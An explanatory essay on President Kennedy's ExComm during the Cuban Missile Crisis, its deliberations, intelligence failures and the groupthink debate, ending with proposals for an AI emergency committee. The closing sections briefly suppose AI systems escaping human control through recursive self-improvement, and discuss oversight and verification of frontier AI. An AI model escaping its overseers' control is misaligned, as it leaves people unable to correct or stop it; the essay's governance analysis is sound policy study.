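# The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm as a model for AI emergency decision-making

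## What the ExComm was and what it did in October 1962

The Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, was the group of roughly thirteen to fifteen advisers who worked with President John F. Kennedy through the Cuban Missile Crisis, the October 1962 confrontation over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Some writers on artificial intelligence bring it up because they expect a few decisions about AI to be made by a similarly small group with similarly little time. *The Scramble*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, names the ExComm and argues that the moment a president gets serious about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will feel much more like the thirteen days of the crisis than like a treaty negotiation. In *Mikko's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Mikko compares the missile crisis to a case in which a Chinese laboratory reaches recursive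 self-improvement, meaning that AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable, and pulls decisively ahead within days or hours. An AI emergency is any sudden event of this sort, such as loss of control over a system, a major attack or a rival's breakthrough, that requires decisions from heads of government within days or weeks. The research organisation RAND runs exercises on such events in which players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level committee of today's National Security Council, which meets without the president and sends the president recommendations.

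### Who sat on it

The ExComm was formally a committee of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's official forum for foreign and security policy. Kennedy first called the group together on 16 October. He signed the order that gave it a name and a membership, *National Security Action Memorandum 196* (1962), on 22 October, two days after the main decision.

The order made Kennedy chairman and listed twelve other regular members by office. They were Vice President Lyndon Johnson; Secretary of State Dean Rusk and his under secretary, George Ball; Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric; Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon; Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother; CIA director John McCone; General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow; Theodore Sorensen, the president's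 counsel and speechwriter; and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. They were to meet every morning at ten in the Cabinet Room until further notice.

Attendance did not strictly follow Kennedy's list. The State Department's *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* for 23 October, the day of the first meeting under the order, lists eleven people as present. They include U. Alexis Johnson, a State Department official who was not on Kennedy's list, but not Rusk, Dillon or Sorensen. The committee also formed subcommittees. According to the CIA's *Establishment of Subcommittee on Communications*, notice of one went to officials including the heads of NASA and the Federal Communications Commission.

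Kennedy had reason to be careful about whose advice he took. In April 1961, three months into his presidency, he had let the CIA land a force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, and Fidel Castro's army beat them within three days. *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Dobbs, 2008) traces Kennedy's mistrust of military assurances to his time commanding a patrol boat in the Pacific, and argues that the Bay of Pigs reinforced it. Kennedy had come out of the war believing that "the military always screws up everything". The ExComm's membership shows some of the change in whom he consulted. Robert Kennedy and Sorensen, who held no foreign-policy posts and had not helped plan the landing, both had regular seats in October 1962.

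### From the photographs to the quarantine

On 14 October 1962, a U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites in Cuba for nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union had repeatedly denied installing. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told Kennedy at 8:45 on the morning of Tuesday 16 October. Kennedy kept his morning appointments to avoid raising suspicion, and met his advisers shortly before noon.

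The Council on Foreign Relations' *JFK Learns That Soviet Missiles Are in Cuba* describes that first meeting. Arthur Lundahl, who ran the CIA's photographic centre, explained that the missiles would put at least a third of the continental United States in range. The group quickly agreed on more U-2 flights, then discussed how to respond. Rusk saw a choice between a quick strike and a warning to the allies and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that would give everyone a chance to pull back. McNamara raised the possibility of a blockade. But the group mostly discussed air strikes, and Kennedy told McNamara to start planning one. Robert Kennedy passed his brother a note comparing himself to Tojo planning Pearl Harbor. Dobbs points out that Robert was also one of that day's leading advocates of an invasion.

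The ExComm almost immediately rejected doing nothing, for reasons more political than military. We know this from the White House tapes, about 43 hours of meetings that Kennedy secretly recorded and archivists later declassified. *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* (Bernstein, 2012) uses them to show that Kennedy, McNamara and Bundy all thought the missiles did not realistically increase the military threat. Kennedy's difficulty was that he had publicly ruled out the missiles in September, and he told the group, "Last month I should have said we don't care."

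That left air strike, invasion, blockade and diplomacy. A strike could destroy the missiles quickly but might well lead to an invasion. A blockade would keep out further weapons but do nothing directly about those already on the island. Diplomacy could have meant approaching Khrushchev privately before any public move. Charles Bohlen, another former ambassador to Moscow, urged this in a letter to Kennedy on 18 October, reasoning that the other courses would still be open if it failed. Bernstein finds no sign that anyone on the committee pushed the idea hard.

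The debate stayed secret for six days, and Kennedy missed much of it. On 17 October most of the group met without him at the State Department at 8:30 in the morning. The Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy Solicits Dwight D. Eisenhower's Advice* describes the advisers arguing over why Khrushchev had put missiles in Cuba. Ball thought he had misjudged how Washington would react. Most of the others thought he had foreseen the reaction and wanted leverage over Berlin. Kennedy sent McCone to Gettysburg to consult his predecessor, Eisenhower, who favoured an air strike. Kennedy then flew to Connecticut to campaign for the midterm elections. By his return, analysts had found sites for a second, longer-range type of missile that could reach nearly all of the continental United States. On 19 October, while Kennedy was campaigning again, the advisers split into working groups, one to write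 up the blockade and another the air strike, and criticised each other's papers.

Robert Kennedy telephoned his brother in Chicago the next morning to say that the group was ready. The president gave a fever as his excuse and flew home. The group met from 2:30 to 5:10 in the afternoon of 20 October, in what was formally the 505th meeting of the NSC. The minutes of the National Security Council (1962) show that more people attended than the later ExComm list would suggest, including Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, several intelligence officers, and the head of the Office of Emergency Planning.

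McNamara argued for the blockade. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *President John F. Kennedy Fakes a Fever*, he thought it would cause the least trouble with allies and was less likely to provoke a Soviet response that ended in general war. He conceded that it might be slow and might make the United States look weak. Kennedy added that the Soviets could keep building with whatever they already had in Cuba. Taylor and Bundy wanted the air strike because more missiles were becoming operational every day and waiting gave the Soviets time to hide them. McNamara replied that a strike would miss some missiles and kill thousands of Soviet soldiers. Moscow would then probably hit back in Europe or Asia, he said, and the ExComm could not count on controlling what came next. Robert Kennedy suggested starting with a blockade and launching air strikes later if it failed.

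McNamara and Stevenson also raised the possibility that the United States might give up its naval base at Guantánamo Bay, or limit its use, and might withdraw its nuclear missiles from Turkey. Kennedy refused any concession on Guantánamo but left the withdrawal from Turkey open. He then ordered the Pentagon to prepare a blockade and be ready to carry out an air strike within 48 to 72 hours if he asked for one.

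Kennedy announced the blockade on television on the evening of Monday 22 October, calling it a quarantine because a blockade is traditionally an act of war. Congressional leaders and allied governments learned of it shortly beforehand, too late to change it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *President John F. Kennedy Tells the World*, senators Richard Russell and William Fulbright told Kennedy in person that a quarantine was too weak, but he kept to his decision. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, and the Canadian prime minister, John Diefenbaker, both disliked being informed rather than consulted, though only Diefenbaker showed his anger.

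### Two messages and a private promise

On the morning of Friday 26 October, Kennedy told the committee that the missiles would leave only if the United States invaded or traded something for them. A letter from Khrushchev offering a deal had already reached the American embassy in Moscow at 9:43 a.m. Washington time, but translating and delivering it took more than eleven hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John Scali Has Lunch With a Soviet Spy*. Khrushchev wrote that if the United States promised not to invade Cuba or support anyone who did, Cuba would no longer need Soviet military specialists.

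At nine the next morning, Radio Moscow broadcast a second message, in which Khrushchev also demanded the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. These nuclear missiles had been installed in Turkey and Italy only about a year before but were already obsolete, and officials had been discussing their removal before the crisis began. The ExComm met three times that Saturday. In the morning it learned that five of the missile sites in Cuba were operational and that a sixth would be within a day. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *"Black Saturday" Threatens a Calamity*, its members agreed that removing the Jupiters under Soviet pressure would shake the NATO allies' confidence and weaken deterrence. Later in the day they heard that a Soviet surface-to-air missile had shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot.

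Kennedy's reply had a public half and a private half. A letter to Khrushchev took up the terms of the first message, with a promise not to invade in return for the verified removal of the missiles. The private half took shape after the ExComm's early-evening session, when Kennedy drew a smaller group into the Oval Office. Rusk proposed that Robert Kennedy tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would go once the crisis was over. Bundy's memoir, which the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, has excerpted alongside the other participants' accounts, puts nine people in the room: the two Kennedys, Rusk, McNamara, Bundy, Ball, Gilpatric, Thompson and Sorensen. They agreed, he wrote, that "no one not in the room was to be informed". (Sorensen remembered six people and Rusk named five.)

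Bundy's nine did not include four of the thirteen regular members: the vice president, the treasury secretary, the director of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Bernstein confirms that Johnson did not know of the bargain.

Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin alone at the Justice Department at 7:45 that evening, and the two men left conflicting records. In *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, Dobrynin (1962) reported that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty over Turkey, needed four to five months to withdraw the missiles, and could say nothing about it in public. In his own *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), dated three days later, Kennedy wrote that he had insisted there could be no deal of any kind. The memorandum also contains a sentence mentioning "four or five months" that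 someone crossed out by hand.

Dobrynin's version has held up. *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (National Security Archive, 2022) recounts how Khrushchev tried to put the bargain in writing and Robert Kennedy handed the letter back. Kennedy told Dobrynin that such a document could do irreparable harm to his own political career. In 1989 Sorensen, who had edited Kennedy's posthumous memoir *Thirteen Days*, admitted cutting a passage of the underlying diary that was very explicit that the Jupiters were part of the deal.

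The committee reconvened at nine that Saturday night. According to the State Department's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* (1962), the president read aloud a message from General Lauris Norstad, NATO's military commander, about the strain that any trade of the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey would put on the alliance. Robert Kennedy had offered Dobrynin that trade about an hour earlier.

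Khrushchev announced on the radio on Sunday 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles. The two governments argued for weeks afterwards about Soviet bombers in Cuba and about inspections. Within hours of the broadcast, Kennedy telephoned former presidents Eisenhower, Truman and Hoover and gave each a false account of how the crisis had ended. The Americans still kept their side of the bargain. Burr and Nuti (2023), in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, date the removal of the last Jupiter in Turkey to 24 April 1963. The Air Force leaders responsible for dismantling the missiles did not know about the deal, and McNamara told the Pentagon lawyer in charge of the operation not to ask why he had the job.

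### What the committee did not know

The psychologist Irving Janis later praised the way the ExComm deliberated, while the historian Sheldon Stern has attacked its reputation. But regardless of how well the group deliberated, much of its information was wrong. Dobbs compared what advisers told Kennedy with American and Soviet evidence that came out later. Most of the table below comes from that comparison; the row on intercontinental missiles is from Bernstein.

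| Subject | What Kennedy and his advisers believed | What was the case |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet personnel in Cuba | 6,000 to 8,000 technicians | 43,000 troops, some of them heavily armed combat units |
| Tactical (short-range) nuclear weapons in Cuba | Unaware of any | 98 warheads |
| Soviet ships carrying missiles, 24 October | About to meet the US Navy | More than 500 miles away; Khrushchev had turned them back over 24 hours earlier |
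| Soviet intercontinental missiles | About 75 | Probably 20 to 44 |
| Cargo of the freighter *Grozny*, 26 October | Probably missile fuel | Ammonia for a nickel plant, as CIA officials had already concluded |

The tactical warheads mattered most to the choice between a quarantine and an attack, because Soviet troops could have used them against an American landing. During the crisis those troops moved nuclear cruise missiles to within fifteen miles of Guantánamo. McCone had warned the meeting on 20 October that nobody could say whether the warheads for the larger missiles had arrived. The National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) records that Soviet nuclear warheads were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December and that American intelligence never detected them. Reconnaissance planes had repeatedly photographed the two bunkers that Dobbs identifies as the main stores, but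 the CIA ruled them out because each had a single security fence, where similar sites in the Soviet Union had several. McNamara learned of the tactical weapons from a Soviet general at a conference in Havana in 1992 and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, had to hold on to a table to steady himself.

On 27 October, Major Charles Maultsby, flying a U-2 towards the North Pole to sample the air for traces of Soviet nuclear tests, lost his way under the northern lights and strayed more than three hundred miles into Soviet airspace. Neither Kennedy nor his advisers had known that such flights were still going on, and Kennedy said of the stray plane, "There's always some son of a bitch that doesn't get the word." Soviet fighters went up to shoot Maultsby down, and the US Air Force sent up two F-102 fighters in case the Soviet planes chased him out over the Bering Strait. American forces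 were at DEFCON 2, one step below the highest state of alert, so the F-102s carried nuclear-tipped missiles instead of conventional ones. By Dobbs's reconstruction, the Air Force's bomber command took an hour and a half to tell McNamara that Maultsby was over Soviet territory, and neither McNamara nor Kennedy heard about the fighters until afterwards.

The other incident happened at sea, and Washington did not learn of it for decades. Four Soviet submarines had sailed for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. Kennedy and his advisers had discussed how the Navy would signal submarines to surface, by dropping practice depth charges near them. On the night of 27 October one of the four, B-59, surfaced with exhausted batteries among American ships and aircraft, which lit it with searchlights and fired past it. According to the National Security Archive's (2022) reconstruction, the captain,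 Valentin Savitsky, thought that war had begun, ordered an emergency dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway down. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the conning tower. He saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. The evidence for this story is weaker than its fame suggests, because it comes from submariners who were not on the conning tower and who spoke publicly only decades later. Arkhipov's one known public account, from 1997, describes the dive and the use of weapons as orders the captain could have given, and leaves out his own part.

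## Whether the committee decided well: Janis and his critics

Irving Janis thought that the ExComm had reasoned well from bad information. He came to the ExComm through his study of the Bay of Pigs. His question in *Groupthink* came from Kennedy, who had asked after the landing failed, "How could we have been so stupid?" Janis answered that the advisers were very able men who got on too well.

### Groupthink and its remedies

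Janis used the term "groupthink" for what happens when members of a close-knit group want to agree so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. They absorb the group's norms so fully that they become less critical of its ideas even in their private thoughts, unlike people who know they disagree but keep quiet for fear that the boss will punish them. Janis thought the danger grew with friendliness and with stress, because people who share responsibility for a vital decision rely on one another for reassurance.

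Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and hold crude stereotypes of the enemy. They press doubters to conform, censor their own doubts and mistake silence for agreement. Some act as "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the leader and the rest of the group.

Janis found nearly all of this in the Bay of Pigs meetings. The advisers assumed that obsolete B-26 bombers could destroy Castro's air force and that a small brigade could hold a beachhead against his army, and none of them questioned the CIA's planners about either assumption. Kennedy asked more sceptical questions than anyone else, but he let the CIA's men rebut each doubt before others could take it up. When he asked the members one by one for their votes, he passed over Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on his staff, though he knew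 Schlesinger had serious misgivings. Schlesinger had put his objections in a memorandum and then said almost nothing at the meetings. At a birthday party Robert Kennedy took him aside, told him the president had made up his mind, and added, "Don't push it any further." Rusk never passed on the objections of three officials outside the group.

Janis thought that Kennedy then changed the way his advisers worked, and that the ExComm avoided the old mistakes although its membership was "essentially the same". The people did change somewhat, though, which weakens the case for crediting the new procedure with the better result. Only five of the seven Bay of Pigs advisers Janis names had regular seats on the ExComm. Schlesinger had none, and Allen Dulles, who had run the CIA in 1961, was gone. The president had also learned to distrust confident planners, which might have helped him under any procedure.

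From the ExComm and from the group that designed the Marshall Plan, Janis drew nine recommendations for what he called vigilant decision-making, the opposite of groupthink:

- Every member should act as a critic, and the leader should accept criticism too.
- The leader should not state a preference at the start.
- Several groups under different leaders should work on the same question.
- Members should try out the group's thinking on trusted staff in their own departments.
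- Outside experts should attend in turn and challenge the core members.
- Someone should play devil's advocate whenever the group compares options.
- The group should spend a long stretch, perhaps a whole session, on a rival's warning signals and possible intentions.
- It should sometimes split into subgroups and then argue out the differences.
- Once members roughly agree, they should hold a "second-chance" meeting to air their remaining doubts.

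The ExComm followed some of these practices. It split into working groups and heard from people with no regular seat, such as Bohlen and Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state. It departed from other practices. Kennedy was hardly impartial when he told McNamara on the first day to start planning an air strike, and the secrecy of the first week left members little room to consult their staffs.

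Janis conceded that open criticism takes time that a fast-moving crisis may not allow, and that extra groups make leaks more likely. A leader who holds back may also face a consensus he cannot accept. According to the *Summary of Irving Janis' Analysis of Foreign Policy Case Studies*, he called his remedies "prescriptive hypotheses" because he had no research proving they worked.

### The test on nineteen crises

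Because a few hand-picked cases cannot establish that procedure matters, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined 19 crises that American presidents had faced since the Second World War. They checked each for seven symptoms of defective decision-making, such as considering too few options, searching poorly for information and making no plans for failure. Outside experts rated each crisis's outcome for its effect on vital American interests and on the level of international conflict. Crises with many symptoms tended to end worse on both measures.

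In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) tested the study against the missile crisis, the best documented of its 19 cases. He argued that the study's sources looked incomplete beside newer evidence, and he questioned its conclusions and its criteria for a good process. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Neither side had the full set of White House tapes, which scholars could not use until 1997.

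One wrong score out of 19 would not overturn the correlation. But if the sources misled Herek and his colleagues about the crisis historians knew best, they could also have misled them about the other 18. There is also reason to expect errors in one direction, because after a success participants tend to remember careful deliberation, and after a fiasco they tend to blame how the meetings went. Anyone who scores the process from their accounts will then find that good process and good results go together, whether or not one caused the other.

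Later research gives Janis partial support. Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, studied 31 decisions made from 1975 to 1993, after the missile crisis, and had 21 foreign policy experts rate the outcomes. The group's structure and its handling of information were both related to the outcomes, while the situation it faced mattered very little. That last finding counts against the alternative explanation that easy crises allow both calm meetings and good outcomes. Schafer and Crichlow still had to score the process from case histories, so the problem with the sources remains.

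The evidence for groupthink as a syndrome is weaker. Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, examined 30 workplace teams facing crises and found that the symptoms fell into two clusters, one associated with better performance and the other with no significant relation to it. A critique in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, found no evidence that the symptoms occur together or that close-knit groups show them most. So one can reasonably believe that careful procedure helps and still doubt that excessive friendliness is what usually undermines it.

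### *Thirteen Days* and the tapes

When Janis wrote, the best-known insider's account of the ExComm was Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days* (1969). Sheldon Stern, the historian at the Kennedy Library from 1977 to 2000, was the first person outside the committee to listen to the recordings of its meetings. He had expected them to confirm the book, but in *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory* he concluded that neither it nor the other members' memoirs can be taken seriously as accurate accounts. He compared some of the book's claims with the tapes in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings* and in a critique of Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson.

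| Claim in *Thirteen Days* | What Stern found |
|---|---|
| Robert Kennedy supported a blockade | On 16 October he argued for an invasion and against a blockade; on 25 October he proposed bombing the missile sites |
| In the first five days the group spent more time on the morality of a surprise attack than on anything else | It was not even one of the main themes |
| The president stayed away from some meetings so that advisers would speak freely | He attended every White House meeting when he was in Washington, and missed others because he was campaigning |
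| Rusk often could not attend | Rusk came to 19 of the 20 recorded meetings |
| Robert Kennedy suggested ignoring Khrushchev's second letter and answering the first | The president secretly accepted the second letter's terms, against almost unanimous advice |

Stern's critique, *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis*, quotes Robert Kennedy at length. On the first day, Kennedy said that "we should just get into it, and get it over with", and wondered aloud about staging an incident at Guantánamo as a pretext, to "sink the Maine again or something". His last recorded words in the crisis were "I'd like to take Cuba back. That would be nice."

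Robert Kennedy had a motive for remembering it differently. Kenneth O'Donnell, an aide to the president, read a draft about six months after the assassination and said, "I thought your brother was president during the missile crisis." Kennedy reportedly answered, "He's not running, and I am." He won a Senate seat in 1964.

Stern overcorrects in places. He disputes that McNamara was the blockade's strongest advocate, citing McNamara's talk of a full invasion, yet McNamara argued for the blockade at the deciding meeting on 20 October. The historian Mark White, in a 2007 essay on Robert Kennedy's role, portrays him as less consistently hawkish than Stern does. Robert Kennedy wanted an invasion on 16 October, privately told his brother on the 18th that he preferred a blockade, and on the 19th made a passionate speech against a surprise attack. The next day he favoured a blockade, with an air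 strike soon afterwards if it failed. Judging him by the tapes alone leaves out the speech of the 19th, his most dovish moment, which survives in written minutes rather than on tape because the advisers met away from the president and his recording system.

The table's row on the president's absences bears most directly on Janis. He advised leaders to withhold their preferences, and a leader who leaves the room on purpose is following that advice, but Stern has shown that Kennedy left for other reasons. The absences may still have helped, since the advisers split into groups and attacked each other's plans while Kennedy was campaigning.

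### The group or the president

Janis's account fits the first week better than the second. On 16 October the president and most of his advisers leaned towards an air strike, but four days later he ordered a blockade. In between, people changed their minds because of what colleagues said. George Ball compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor and warned that it would be a beginning and not an end. Two days later Robert Kennedy told his brother that "George Ball has a hell of a good point." Thompson argued that a blockade would lead to negotiations, and White credits him with getting the president to think harder about it. This was an improvement on 1961, when Robert Kennedy had told a doubter to be quiet.

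Even so, the group considered too few options, which is the first defect on Janis's own list. Its members dismissed a purely diplomatic approach early and hardly returned to it. In *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, Schwarz (2013) thinks it was fairly obvious that the sensible course was to offer Khrushchev a private exchange of missiles before issuing any public ultimatum. The crisis ended in roughly that way, but only after a week of much greater danger.

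On 27 October the president was wiser than the committee. He told his advisers that to any rational man the exchange Khrushchev had proposed "will look like a very fair trade", and nearly all of them opposed it. Thompson, whose advice *Thirteen Days* calls uncannily accurate, was among the most persistent opponents. Janis recommended that advisers contradict a president to his face, so it is awkward for him that this open discussion still produced mostly bad advice.

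Kennedy then settled the matter in a smaller meeting and kept the decision from the rest of the committee. *Missiles of Next October*, from the Heritage Foundation, quotes the historian John Lewis Gaddis as saying of the committee that Kennedy "bypassed it at the most critical moments". Philip Brenner of American University, endorsing Stern's book, says that Kennedy steered the discussions towards the conclusions he wanted. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, cites John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato, who defend the meetings as "models of free-wheeling discussions" in which the president finally broke a deadlock. Katzenstein objects that in ten days of talks the hawks and doves never reached an agreement that Kennedy could have acted on, and that Kennedy was working behind his advisers' backs.

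Stern and Robert Kennedy agree that much depended on who was president. Stern writes that nuclear war would have been nearly certain if Robert Kennedy had been president and had acted on the views he expressed. Robert Kennedy thought that a catastrophic war would have been very likely if any of half a dozen ExComm members had been president.

Qureshi (2026), in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, makes the more basic complaint that the ExComm worked from a false premise throughout. Its members assumed that Khrushchev had sent the missiles as part of a plan against West Berlin, when he was responding to American missiles in Turkey and covert operations against Cuba. If so, the committee failed to work out what its rival intended, a task Janis thought deserved its own session. But its members also heard the better explanation on the first day, when Taylor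 said that the missiles were meant to make up for weak Soviet intercontinental forces and Rusk passed on McCone's point that Khrushchev lived under the threat of American weapons in Turkey. And some historians still think Berlin was part of Khrushchev's motive.

Qureshi adds that the White House punished Adlai Stevenson for dissenting by smearing him as an appeaser. The best-known attack appeared after the crisis, in a *Saturday Evening Post* article that drew on an off-the-record interview with the president. Dobbs notes that the article portrayed the Kennedys as standing up to Stevenson over a missile trade, when the president had just made one. The article cannot have silenced Stevenson during the crisis, and he had spoken up on October 20, but it would have made later dissenters more careful.

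### What the success taught

The military historian Eliot Cohen argued in "Why We Should Stop Studying the Cuban Missile Crisis", a mid-1980s essay that Dobbs summarises, that the crisis was unlike the others America has faced and offers statesmen "precious little historical guidance". He also thought it had done harm by leading Kennedy's advisers to believe that they could manage military confrontations by sending carefully measured signals, without much help from the military. In Vietnam they used bombing to signal resolve, much as they had used the quarantine, and Hanoi matched each escalation. Clark Clifford, who replaced McNamara as defence secretary, later wrote that the war's architects were "deeply influenced by the lessons of the Cuban missile crisis".

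Cohen's argument also raises a problem for Janis, who counted the Vietnam escalation among his worst examples of groupthink. Rusk and McNamara served on the ExComm and later advised Lyndon Johnson on Vietnam. If the ExComm had learned a better way to decide, the lesson was lost within about three years, under a different president. Johnson may have dropped Kennedy's procedures, or Kennedy may have mattered more than the procedures did. Cohen argues that success in the missile crisis made the advisers overconfident, and a feeling of invulnerability is the first symptom on Janis's list.

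Dobbs accepts much of this and adds the example of Iraq. Five months before the 2003 invasion, George W. Bush cited Kennedy's speech on the missiles to justify acting early against a threat, but did not mention that Kennedy had resisted calls for a military strike. Dobbs still thinks the crisis deserves study because it is the best-documented example of a president making decisions in extreme danger. He believes later presidents can learn about pitfalls from it, even if they cannot learn what to do. Kennedy had used history this way himself. Earlier in 1962 he read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, about how Europe stumbled into the First World War, and made his aides read it.

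But Dobbs thinks most studies focus on the wrong part of the crisis. By the end of October neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted war, and it was unclear whether they could control events. The worst moments of 27 October happened far from the Cabinet Room. Overloaded circuits delayed "emergency" naval messages by four hours, so even a flawless discussion would have relied on outdated information.

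In *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, Glaeser (2025) argues that leaders lose some control over their soldiers once the soldiers deploy and expect an attack. In barracks, soldiers follow a distant chain of command over reliable channels. After they deploy, they are influenced more by the officers beside them and by their own sense of what the job requires. The Soviet commander in Cuba had ordered his forces not to fire without his confirmation, but on 27 October he was ill and out of reach, and his deputies had the U-2 shot down. Many of Kennedy's advisers took this as Moscow's answer to the negotiations. Each leader knew that his own forces were hard to control but assumed that the other's were obeying orders, so each could mistake an accident for deliberate escalation.

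### Process or leader, skill or luck

Those who credit the ExComm's process can point to the move from air strike to blockade, while those who credit Kennedy can point to the missile trade. If the process was responsible for the outcome, another president could copy it in the next crisis. But if the outcome depended on Kennedy's judgement, the same methods would have served a more warlike president badly, because most of the advice on 27 October would have confirmed his instincts.

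The crisis ended peacefully, but that is weaker evidence of good decisions than it looks. Suppose that a vigilant group would avoid war nine times in ten and a careless one seven times in ten. Someone who first thought the ExComm equally likely to be either kind should, on learning that there was no war, raise the probability that it was vigilant to only about 56 per cent. The peaceful outcome would be strong evidence only if careless groups nearly always ended up at war, and there have been too few nuclear crises to tell. Historians have nevertheless ranked Kennedy's handling of the crisis tenth among the best American foreign policy decisions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

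How much of the outcome was luck depends partly on what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused his offer. Glaeser thinks Kennedy would probably have ordered an invasion, because troops were moving into place, looking soft on communism was politically damaging at home, and most of the ExComm favoured invading if the blockade failed. More than 90,000 American soldiers were ready to land in Cuba, and the planners did not know that the defenders had tactical nuclear weapons. On Glaeser's view, Khrushchev probably prevented an invasion by accepting the offer. Dobbs gives Kennedy more credit, because on 27 October Kennedy was also preparing a public exchange of the missiles in Turkey and Cuba in case the private offer failed. Kennedy never had to choose between the invasion and the public exchange, because Khrushchev gave way the next morning.

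## Proposals and exercises for an AI crisis committee

*The Scramble*, the essay that predicts an AI crisis will resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis, begins with an imagined meeting. A president frightened of superintelligence summons the heads of the AI companies and his national security advisers to the White House. He asks whether the companies can slow down as their systems approach dangerous abilities. Some of the company heads admit that they have no good plan for slowing down, because a competitor might undercut them. He also asks whether China would slow down, and what to do if it won't.

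The essay, published in September 2026, uses the ExComm more to predict how leaders would handle an AI crisis than as a model to copy. It doesn't discuss subgroups, devil's advocates or Janis's other practices. It uses the comparison mainly to argue against relying on treaties, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement, and a president who fears losing control of AI within months won't wait that long.

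### The meeting and the interim deal

*The Scramble* allows two to four weeks for the first round of decisions, during which the government would secure an initial deal to gain about three months. American AI companies would sign a "Pacing Charter", a voluntary promise to stop before recursive self-improvement, and would let one another and the government check that they were keeping it. According to the essay, China would have to join early because the United States neither would nor should go far alone.

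The checking would be crude. Probably only a few data centres could handle the training runs that matter, so the government would watch those using methods it already trusts, such as spies, satellites and inspectors. Most of this would rest on the president's executive powers. Meanwhile, the government would spend heavily on better verification tools, hoping to replace the interim deal with a lasting one that involves other countries and perhaps Congress.

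Much of the essay is a list of questions the president would probably ask. How likely are we to lose control if the companies carry on? How large is our lead over China, and could Beijing be hiding data centres we don't know about? What happens if a Chinese company makes a breakthrough during the pause, or steals the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of the best American system? Which companies have to sign the charter for it to work? Who decides when the pause ends, and how do you keep that decision away from people who profit from resuming, or from never resuming? The essay guesses that China is about six months behind and would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the Americans had stopped, because it could no longer learn from watching them advance.

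Researchers could work on most of these questions now, and the essay urges them to write the president's briefing memo before anyone calls the meeting. By its count, fewer than 100 people work full-time on monitoring and verifying frontier AI, and it expects that number to grow a hundredfold or more once a government takes the problem seriously. Today's researchers should therefore prepare what a president could use in the first weeks, such as inspection protocols, thermal and satellite monitoring, and advice on bargaining with China. Elaborate cryptographic proofs of what a data centre has been training can wait until more funding arrives. Kennedy's advisers had an easier start because they were choosing among options that the armed forces and diplomats already knew how to carry out.

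The essay also appeared on LessWrong, where readers disagreed with parts of it. One liked the framing but struggled to think of more than a couple of weeks' worth of advance work. That estimate seems too low, because many of the president's questions have no good answer yet, but it's fair to criticize the essay for listing questions in more detail than tasks.

Another reader thought the harder problem was getting someone powerful to call the meeting. This reader cited *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which an oversight committee decides what to do about a dangerous system only after a whistleblower leaks to the press. Kennedy didn't need a leak because he had the U-2 photographs and his advisers accepted what they showed. Evidence that an AI system is about to escape control might be much easier to dispute.

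A third objection concerns timing. The essay argues against an immediate pause on the grounds that there is no political will for one and that experience with more capable models has been useful. One reader replied that pausing now is simpler and safer than agreeing to a future pause and then picking exactly the right moment, particularly since a pause becomes more fragile as dangerous abilities get closer. Another doubted that safety researchers had learned much from the past year's frontier models, because most of the good papers used smaller ones.

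The essay's preference for simple checks got more support from a reader, who proposed sending inspectors to look in person for the high-speed networking cables that a large training run needs. The reader conceded that a country could still use its chips to research better algorithms, so the inspections would only gain time.

### Who calls the meeting

In 1962, the evidence from the U-2's cameras took two days to reach the president. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation in Washington, has published a plan to give AI warnings a similarly short route. The plan, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, does not mention the ExComm. It would enlarge the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, into "CAISI+".

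A statute would make the centre's director the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the NSC. The director could put threat assessments into the President's Daily Brief and contact the national security adviser directly. More unusually, the director could convene emergency sessions of the Principals Committee or the Deputies Committee, one level below it.

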